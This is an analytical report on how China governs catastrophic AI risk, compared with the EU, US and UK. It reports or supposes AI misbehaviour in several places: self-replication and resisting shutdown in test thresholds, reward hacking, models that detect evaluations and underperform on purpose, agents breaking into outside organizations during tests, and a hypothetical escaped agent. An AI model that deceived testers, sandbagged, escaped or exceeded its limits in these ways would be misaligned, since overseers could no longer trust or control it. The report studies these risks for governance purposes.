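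No penalty over catastrophic risk is known, which makes the record of use the weakest part of enforcement in that area. This is partly because companies have no specific duty on catastrophic risk, so officials can't easily punish them over it. Some supervision also stays private. Even in the ByteDance case, the CAC did not disclose the full penalties, and officials can question a developer privately during filing. If they had asked a company to postpone a dangerous model, outsiders would probably have seen only a late release.

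## What Chinese developers do, and how their models test

A voluntary guideline can work without penalties if companies change their behaviour because of it. The best evidence of this would be a step that no binding rule requires and that puts the company at a disadvantage, such as holding back a finished model to test it for dangerous abilities. But a company might also do this to win customers or keep up with American competitors, so it matters when the company acted and what other companies were doing.

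### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a safety pledge from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that they promised to attack their own models to find severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what their frontier models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for keeping those models secure. The wording closely resembles the commitments that developers from several countries had made at an AI summit in Seoul earlier that year. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign those commitments at the summit.

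Promises this general are hard to check. A company that asks its chatbot a few hundred questions about banned political topics could call that red-teaming. If it had instead promised to test each new flagship model for self-replication and publish the result before launch, anyone could check whether it did.

CAICT has no power to punish a company that breaks its promises, so most known checks come from outsiders. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. In July 2025 companies renewed the Chinese commitments under CnAISDA, the network of safety institutions, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. Thirteen companies signed separate commitments on agent safety in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

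### One risk, from threshold to response

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the research group Concordia AI published a much more specific document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an unacceptable risk.

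Evaluators could assess self-replication, for example, by giving a model an agent's tools inside a sandbox and seeing how close it gets to running a copy of itself. They might draw the yellow line at a model that can copy itself to a prepared machine when told to, and the red line at a model that does this unprompted and keeps the copy running when people try to stop it.

A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. If it crosses the yellow line, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and control the release, perhaps by offering the model only to vetted customers and preventing it from renting servers. If it crosses the red line, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both. TC260's guidelines describe similar dangers but do not tie test results to decisions in this way.

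The yellow zone is hard to apply to open-weight models because a developer cannot control the deployment of a model that anyone can download. A company that followed this scheme strictly would publish weights only for models in the green zone.

In the first round of tests, every recent frontier model fell in the green or yellow zone. AI45Lab's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, followed in February 2026 and extended the tests to agents. The models it lists include Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and a ByteDance model with 36 billion parameters. All three are open models, so the laboratory could test them without asking for access. The ByteDance model is small by current standards, so its results may not apply to the company's most capable systems.

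In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can require Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu to hand over a model before launch, or that its findings influence regulatory approval. They also point out that the laboratory develops frontier models itself, so it may be evaluating its competitors.

### What outside assessors found

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade leading developers twice a year. In late 2025 the institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Such frameworks had become common elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with one, more than double the number a year earlier.

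None of the three Chinese companies had published a framework by June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence for its next edition. The table shows how their grades changed between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

| Subject | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D to D- | D- both times | D to F |
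| Current harms | D to C- | D+ to C- | D+ to D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- both times | F to D- | F both times |
| Existential safety | F both times | F both times | F both times |
| Governance and accountability | D to F | D+ to D- | D to F |
| Information sharing | C- to D | D+ to D | C- to D- |

All three also received an F in 2026 for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. In the framework grades, reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for having signed safety commitments, although one reviewer called those commitments "generic". Z.ai and Alibaba also gained a little for having dedicated safety teams. The French company Mistral scored below DeepSeek overall, so low scores are not limited to Chinese companies.

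The lower grades do not necessarily mean that the companies became less careful, because the institute added two indicators in 2026 and reviewers can weight the indicators as they choose. The institute also relies mainly on public information, so it often cannot tell whether a company tests poorly or just says little about its tests. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

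Assessors need to look at both documents and models, because a company can release a fairly well-behaved model and still give outsiders little reason to trust its next one. Alibaba is an example. Reviewers thought that its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks, and that it disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, but it got a failing grade on risk assessment.

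The index does not grade Moonshot or ByteDance, but a broader count by the research firm SemiAnalysis includes both. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine of those results were available by launch day. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

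The 3.6% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it counts a small, specialized model the same as a flagship. SemiAnalysis also gave no equivalent figure for American companies. Its finding about frontier models is more worrying because such tests matter most for those models.

Companies may also test privately. Before launching a public chatbot, they have to assess its answers for the CAC, and they rarely publish the results. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese law requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Chinese developers' technical papers describe agents that misbehaved on company systems, though he found no paper reporting an escape from a properly secured sandbox.

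Government rules can also discourage disclosure. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said the flaws were already public. It later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Keeping a dangerous flaw secret until someone fixes it is sensible, but it also deprives outsiders of one way to see how good the model is at hacking.

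### New precautions in 2026

In mid-August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and claimed that it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor, *New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, 2026). Customers could use the model immediately, but the company said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after more safety evaluation (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk. The weights are now public.

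A staged release helps because, while the model runs only on the company's own servers, staff can watch for customers who try to use it for attacks, block them and retrain the model. After publication, they can't do any of this for downloaded copies. But delaying publication is a safeguard only if a bad result can extend the delay, and Z.ai had no published framework setting out which results would.

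The delay may also have been good for business, because once a model's weights are out, other companies can host it and compete for customers. Z.ai's two weeks gave it a short period as the only seller. Moonshot had already planned a slightly shorter gap when it unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Scientific American reports that demand was so strong that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after three days. Unlike Moonshot, Z.ai publicly gave safety as a reason for its delay.

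Two more companies took steps in October. *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and, two weeks later, that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. How much the department matters depends on whether it can delay a product. ByteDance also had a more ordinary reason to strengthen its compliance staff, since in April the CAC had publicly criticized three of its apps over AI labels.

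Moonshot's limits address a real danger, but their effect depends on where the company applies them. If it blocks requests on its own service, the limits will not affect someone who runs the published K3 weights on a private server. If it trains a new model to refuse such requests, the refusals will be built into the weights, but a skilled user may be able to remove them with further training.

Some developers also understand how misalignment arises during training. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Colville quotes a June 2026 paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team calls this "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". DeepSeek has also worked on reducing reward hacking in agents. Both companies have a commercial reason to reduce it, because customers do not want an assistant that cheats, but they have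 less reason to test whether a model that cheats would also resist being shut down.

### How Concordia's risk monitor works

Concordia AI runs a monitor that compares frontier models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each risk, evaluators measure how capable a model is in the relevant field and how safely it behaves, then combine the two scores into a risk index.

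As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the index is a model's capability score out of 100, multiplied by the share of safety tests it fails. A model with a capability of 40 that fails 20% of the tests has an index of 8. If its successor has a capability of 80 and still fails 20%, the index doubles to 16, although the model behaves no worse. To keep the index at 8, the developer would have to halve the failure rate to 10%.

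This is a sensible way to measure risk, because a weak model that readily agrees to help build a weapon may be less dangerous than a strong one that agrees only occasionally. It also means a rising index doesn't prove that developers have become careless, so readers need to see both scores to know what changed.

*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports the monitor's first results, which cover the year to the third quarter of 2025. The highest risk index recorded so far rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This running record can't fall, even if every new model is safer than the last. The trends for individual model families are more informative. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and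 then improved on cyberattacks.

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Developers have had years of practice training models to refuse dangerous requests, and Chinese developers must test for refusals before launching a public chatbot. No comparable rule requires them to test for resistance to shutdown. The finding is consistent with that difference, but it is weak evidence about the effect of Chinese rules because the report also covers foreign models.

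Concordia launched a second version of the monitor on 19 July. By August it had reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. New tests can change scores even if the models stay the same, so the August figures may not be directly comparable with those from 2025. Still, the rise would fit a year in which models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

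Concordia calls the monitor an independent evaluation. Concordia works with the Shanghai laboratory and with TC260, but it is more independent than the laboratory because it does not sell a frontier model. Neither the monitor nor the laboratory's tests can stop a model's release.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT is closer to the government, but its tests are also voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to enter. Companies register to have their models assessed and receive a certificate afterwards. CAICT planned the 2026 evaluations for June and July, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

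In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk that they would produce faulty code or help with cyberattacks as high for two models, medium for nine, low for three and controllable for one. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter, had missed these tests and has corrected his earlier view that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed to hallucinations.

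CAICT anonymizes most of its results, which limits their use. A software company choosing among the 15 models would want to avoid the two in the high-risk group, but might not be able to find out which they are. Anonymity may be necessary to persuade companies to take part, but it also removes most of the commercial pressure that a bad rating could create.

Other results show how varied CAICT's idea of safety is. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6% of the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and called this a new type of content risk. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 tripled its rate of harmful output when testers tried to manipulate it. In early 2026 CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

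We would expect that gap if developers had mostly trained models to pass content tests. A model can learn to avoid a banned sentence without learning that it shouldn't delete a stranger's files. CAICT's new benchmark category for deception and loss of control could give developers a reason to work on such behaviour, especially if CAICT identifies the developers when it publishes the results.

### What open weights do to enforcement

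Chinese regulators have the most influence over a model before its developer publishes the weights. They can still act afterwards, but many of their usual methods no longer work.

| What an official might want | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | The developer can wait for the results | The results come too late for copies already downloaded |
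| A repair | The developer changes one model | Each user decides whether to replace an old copy |
| Fewer dangerous requests | The developer can monitor users and block accounts | People who run their own copies can avoid monitoring |
| No public chatbot based on the model in China | The CAC can withhold approval | The CAC can still withhold approval or close the service |
| No use of the model abroad | The developer can decline foreign customers | Foreign users already have the file |

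The fourth row matters because public services in China must follow the filing rules even if they use open models. If a company builds a chatbot on a downloaded model, the CAC can still shut it down. But the agency may never notice people who use the model privately. If 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and officials somehow delete 99% of the copies, 100 people still have the file and can share it again.

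Modified versions make this harder. According to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese base models. A modified model may have a new name and weaker safeguards. The two Tongji University scholars who proposed a permanent centre for assessing open models also warned that China lacked an adequate way to track how such models spread.

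Open weights have safety benefits too. The Shanghai laboratory could test GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 without negotiating access, and researchers can examine an open model in ways that a company would not allow on its own servers. These benefits would be greater if trusted evaluators received the weights a few weeks before everyone else.

Beijing has so far accepted the risks of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable danger. Open models also spread Chinese technology abroad and may improve the country's reputation. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's position, and that it might respond by restricting releases without explaining what had happened. The model that caused the incident would still be available,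 though a restriction could prevent later releases.

### Guidelines, markets or foreign practice?

Foreign practice best explains the form that Chinese safety work takes. The 2024 commitments resemble those from Seoul, and the Shanghai laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute. Before Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights, Anthropic had already restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability and released a successor with safeguards. Some foreign influence may be accidental. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a Hugging Face user says that GLM-5.3 refuses requests in the same wording as Claude and suspects that Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers. One user's impression proves little, but such copying would give a Chinese model some American safeguards without any decision by a regulator.

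Markets explain much of the choice between open and closed models. Developers told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no government pressure to close their weights. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, technicians at Moonshot said that the company's researchers preferred open models, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. In their account, neither group argued on safety grounds.

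It is harder to credit the guidelines for these steps. TC260 published the third edition of the Framework about a month after Z.ai delayed releasing its weights, so that edition can't have caused the delay, though the 2025 edition or Xi's speech in July might have contributed. ByteDance's and Moonshot's steps became public in the weeks after the third edition, so the guidelines may have influenced them. But they also came after the attack on Hugging Face, and Moonshot's became public less than two weeks after ministries proposed to ban exports of AI built for cyberattacks. A company that earns money abroad has good reason to prepare for such a ban.

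Binding rules have a clearer effect. Graylin reports that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed much of the Chinese companies' ratings to government regulation and criticized the companies for leaving extreme risks to the authorities. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who helped draft a model AI law, has said that China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". If developers do little more than the rules require, a short mandatory test for self-replication would probably change their behaviour more than another edition of the Framework.

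Some developers told Graylin that American chip controls leave them with too little computing power for safety tests. This may be partly true of large evaluations, but the developers also want the controls lifted, and many useful tests need little computing power. A company that trains frontier models could easily run a few hundred sandbox trials.

Chinese officials seem to have power over DeepSeek even without passing a law. Graylin describes the company as partly state-owned and dependent on the expectation of state support, so the government could ask it to publish a safety framework or rejoin the industry commitments. As of June 2026, DeepSeek still had no published framework and had the lowest grade of the three Chinese companies in the index. Officials may have asked in private, but the public record suggests that they have not made it a priority.

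## How other governments compare

No binding Chinese rule requires developers to test models for deception or self-replication. Whether we can infer anything about China's drafters from this depends partly on what other governments require. China, the United States, Britain and the European Union all backed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned problems of human control. Since all four accepted the same description of the danger, we can compare what each has done about it.

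The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Question | China | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do officials describe catastrophic risk? | Yes, in most detail in the Framework of September 2026 | Yes, including loss of control | Yes, in state law and some federal statements | Yes |
| Does a binding rule address it? | Not specifically | Yes, since August 2025 | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027; no general federal law | No |
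| Who can inspect a model? | The CAC, for public services | The European Commission | Federal testers, if the developer agrees | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees |
| Who can stop a model? | The CAC, for public services in China | The Commission, for the EU market | No agency in general, though export controls can limit foreign access | Nobody under an AI law |
| Has anyone used that power against catastrophic risk? | No known case | Requests for information since August 2026; no known recall or fine | Export orders have delayed foreign access to one model | No such power exists |

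### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By October 2026 the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵, so a company that offered such a model in Europe would have these duties. A European rule on loss of control may therefore bind a Chinese developer before a Chinese rule does. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, names DeepSeek among the companies that the Commission's AI Office will monitor.

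Article 55 of the act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out one way to comply, which developers don't have to use. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta did not. Meta must show by other means that it complies with Article 55, and signing the Code doesn't prove that the other companies comply.

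A company that follows the Code first writes a safety framework that defines measurable levels of model capability for each risk and the safeguards each level needs. It must always consider four risks, which CSET lists as mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Before the company puts a model on the market, it tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for anything the tests missed. If the risk is too high, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

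The company then sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision. It includes the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The full text, available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also covers models that deceive their testers, including those that detect an evaluation and deliberately underperform. TC260 described the same behaviour in 2026, but the European text connects it to a decision about whether to release the model.

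Under this system, each company still chooses its own capability levels and judges its own risks. A lenient company could set its limits so high that it would never have to hold back a model, and the AI Office would have to notice this and challenge the company's reasoning.

The Code is more exact about incidents. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Under TC260's voluntary emergency guidelines, by contrast, an escaped copy that had not yet harmed anyone might receive the lowest grade.

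### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

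The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to limit the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after its own evaluation has given it serious and well-founded reasons for concern. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

Officials used the mildest of these powers, requests for information, within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. In one set, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In the other, it asked developers of some of the most advanced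 models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

The EU AI Office sent safety requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. During the summer, agents from both companies had broken into outside organizations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the companies told the Commission about these incidents before they told the public. The AI Office then decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and asked for more. A request for information is only a first step, but this one concerned AI systems that had acted outside their limits, and no known Chinese enforcement case concerns such systems.

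The Commission has had trouble finding staff and getting access to models. In July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A year later, the office's model evaluation unit had 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, although the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, European officials also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is now building its own secure test environments, but these won't help if another government keeps the model out of Europe.

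The EU also faces some of the economic and political pressures that might explain Chinese caution. It delayed parts of the AI Act and abandoned a plan to make AI companies easier to sue. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies. The Commission would have to expect a similar reaction if it tried to recall an American AI model.

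The European Union, like China, punishes harmful content more readily than catastrophic risk. Its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These limits are more than double those for a developer that neglects systemic risk. Content violations are easier to prove, and their victims are already known.

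### Federal promises and state laws in America

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, like the pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. With an outside auditor, the accord would go further than the Chinese pledge, provided the auditor could see the models and publish bad results.

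Federal testing also depends on consent. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with their developers, and it has no general power to demand a model or delay its release. The federal government can use export controls to keep a model from foreign users, as the Mythos orders show. But these controls, like the ones China proposed in October, govern who may receive a technology. They don't require a developer to find out whether its model deceives people. After the attack on Hugging Face, some members of Congress proposed a "kill switch" rule that would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down a model that posed a severe risk.

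California has gone further. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The act defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it covers include a model evading its developer's control.

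Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state cannot order a company to hold back a model, so the law relies mainly on publicity and the company's own promises.

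New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes with the legislature, and the final law has no such ban. Similar evidence of politicians removing a published safety measure before it could take effect is missing for China. The New York case also shows that a strict rule can disappear in a system with free elections and an open legislature.

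State laws on AI also cover much more ordinary harms. For example, Illinois' rules on AI in hiring, in effect since January 2026, are meant to prevent discrimination.

### Testing without power in Britain

Britain has built up expertise without giving it legal force. The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, recruits from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs of the European Code praised its head-hunters, fast hiring and unusually high pay, and noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

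The institute depends on developers to give it access to a model before release. Its staff try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards, then tell the developer what they found. In 2024, for instance, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. The developer can fix a weakness, delay the release or go ahead anyway. The institute can then warn ministers or publish its findings, but it can't block the launch.

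Companies have reasons to cooperate. They get expert testing, and they would rather not surprise a government that might later regulate them. They may also show more to a tester that cannot punish them. But a company can stop cooperating when it expects a bad result, which is when the public most needs the test. CAICT's voluntary evaluations have the same weakness.

In an early 2025 document on AI cybersecurity, the UK government repeated its promise to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI systems, and to strengthen the institute. Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill to do this. China has also repeatedly promised an AI law without publishing a draft, so a long delay doesn't by itself show that officials fail to understand the danger.

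### One deceptive model in four systems

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model does surprisingly badly on a routine test of hacking skills. Staff read its written reasoning and find that it recognized the test and failed on purpose to avoid restrictions. It has not escaped or harmed anyone. The company plans to offer the model to the public in three weeks.

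In China, the company would have no specific duty to tell anyone about the result. An ethics committee might learn of it if the project counted as high-risk. The CAC could delay a public launch, but its standard filing test has no questions about deception, so officials would probably never learn of the result if the company didn't report it. They could suspend a chatbot that launched without filing, but there is no specific penalty for hiding a test result that shows deception.

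In the EU, a company that had signed the Code would have to include the result in its risk assessment and could proceed only if it judged the risk acceptable. The deception does not clearly fit any type of incident with a reporting deadline, because nobody has suffered harm and no breach has occurred. The AI Office would normally learn about it from the company's report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. If officials think the company is acting in good faith, it can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must immediately send an interim report justifying the release.

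The Commission's power to intervene during those three weeks is less certain. Four European lawmakers, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. But the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says it can enforce the act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. In this case the model has stayed inside the company, so enforcement would be doubtful even by Regnier's account. Once the model was on sale in Europe, the Commission could seek to restrict or recall it. It could also fine the company up to $60 million, or 3% of its revenue, for breaking its duties.

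Under California's law, whether a company must report a model's deception depends on the purpose of the test that revealed it. Critical safety incidents include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. However, the law excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The hacking test was not designed to provoke deception, so the company might have to report the result within 15 days, but it would not have to if the same model had been caught in a test for deception. The exclusion spares companies that deliberately search for bad behaviour from filing a report each time they find some.

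No Californian official could delay the launch. But if the company's published framework promised to hold back a model like this one, the attorney general could penalize the company for breaking that promise. A $1 million penalty would be 0.05% of the company's revenue, so bad publicity would probably worry its managers more. After 1 January 2027, New York could require a report within 72 hours if the deception met the state's own definition of an incident. The company would not have to tell anyone at the federal level, although an auditor appointed under the White House accord might find out.

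In Britain, the company would not have to tell anyone. If the AI Security Institute already had access to the model, its staff might discover the deception and urge the company to wait, but the company could ignore them without legal penalty.

All four systems depend heavily on what the developer's staff find and disclose. Whistleblowers are important because managers may stay silent about a test, and a regulator can't ask about one it doesn't know exists. The AI Office has a confidential reporting tool, and California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

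If the company published the model's weights instead of launching a chatbot, the CAC would lose its main point of control, because the filing rules exempt such releases. The European Code would still apply, and it suggests that developers consider withholding the weights at first.

### The China–US dialogue

An international body could help if national regulators were too weak or did not trust one another. China recently agreed to join two such efforts, the first with the United States. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Negotiators discussed AI again during trade talks in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. At the Washington summit later that month, the two leaders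 agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The American government calls its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing avoided the name. Its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the meeting took place.

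Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has suggested topics that match the dangers in TC260's Framework, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). But the White House gave no date for opening the incident channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that the two sides had also not settled which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

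Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before either government can warn the other, its own companies have to report serious incidents to it. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they pass it on. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent entering websites or other internet resources in either country without permission.

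Suppose a Chinese company's agent escaped during a test and broke into an American hospital's network. Chinese law already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, so Beijing might learn of the attack quickly and could then warn Washington. If the agent had only hidden its hacking ability during the test, the company would have no specific duty to report it, and Beijing would have nothing to pass on. The channel between the two governments would therefore be much more useful for responding to incidents than for preventing them.

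The dialogue could still change domestic rules indirectly. A Chinese official who wanted companies to report deceptive models could argue that China needed the reports to keep its side of an agreement. American officials could make the same argument to Congress. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks talks could also help each government understand the risks. But he doubts the two countries can agree on much more while they compete so closely in AI.

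### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The other effort is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and the number of founding members later rose to 38. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026), making China the first member to do so (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)). Russia's government accepted the agreement under a resolution that took effect on 26 November.

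The organization aims to promote cooperation and develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*. Most of its planned work is about spreading the technology. The Russian business site Klerk.ru lists exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, joint research and education, and using AI in industry and medicine. Xi has described the organization as a response to developing countries' needs (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

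None of these published functions includes inspecting a model, ordering a test or delaying a release. The signatories named in these accounts include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Indonesia and Russia, but not the United States, where several of the most advanced developers are based. The organization might train evaluators or recommend common tests, which its members could then write into their own laws. But a Chinese regulator would still need China's central government to give it the power to stop a dangerous model.

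### Is China's gap unusual?

Enforcement records elsewhere suggest that China's gap is common. No government in the table is known to have blocked a model's release to its own public because of catastrophic risk. The Commission has had its powers for only four months and first used them to ask questions. Britain and the American federal government rely on voluntary testing, while California can punish companies for failing to disclose information but cannot delay a launch. Britain's institute also has the same gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society found in both Beijing and Washington.

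There is also a good argument that China's gap between warnings and binding rules is unusual. The EU and California have turned warnings about loss of control into duties with penalties, while the CAC and TC260 have left theirs in a voluntary Framework. The CAC is also better placed to act than most foreign regulators, because it already approves public chatbots before launch. British officials, for example, would need a new law to delay a release.

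The two arguments concern different things, and both are partly right. China is behind the EU and California on binding rules for catastrophic risk, and roughly level with Britain and the American federal government. It is ahead of all of them in routinely checking AI services before they are released to the public, but those checks mainly cover content.

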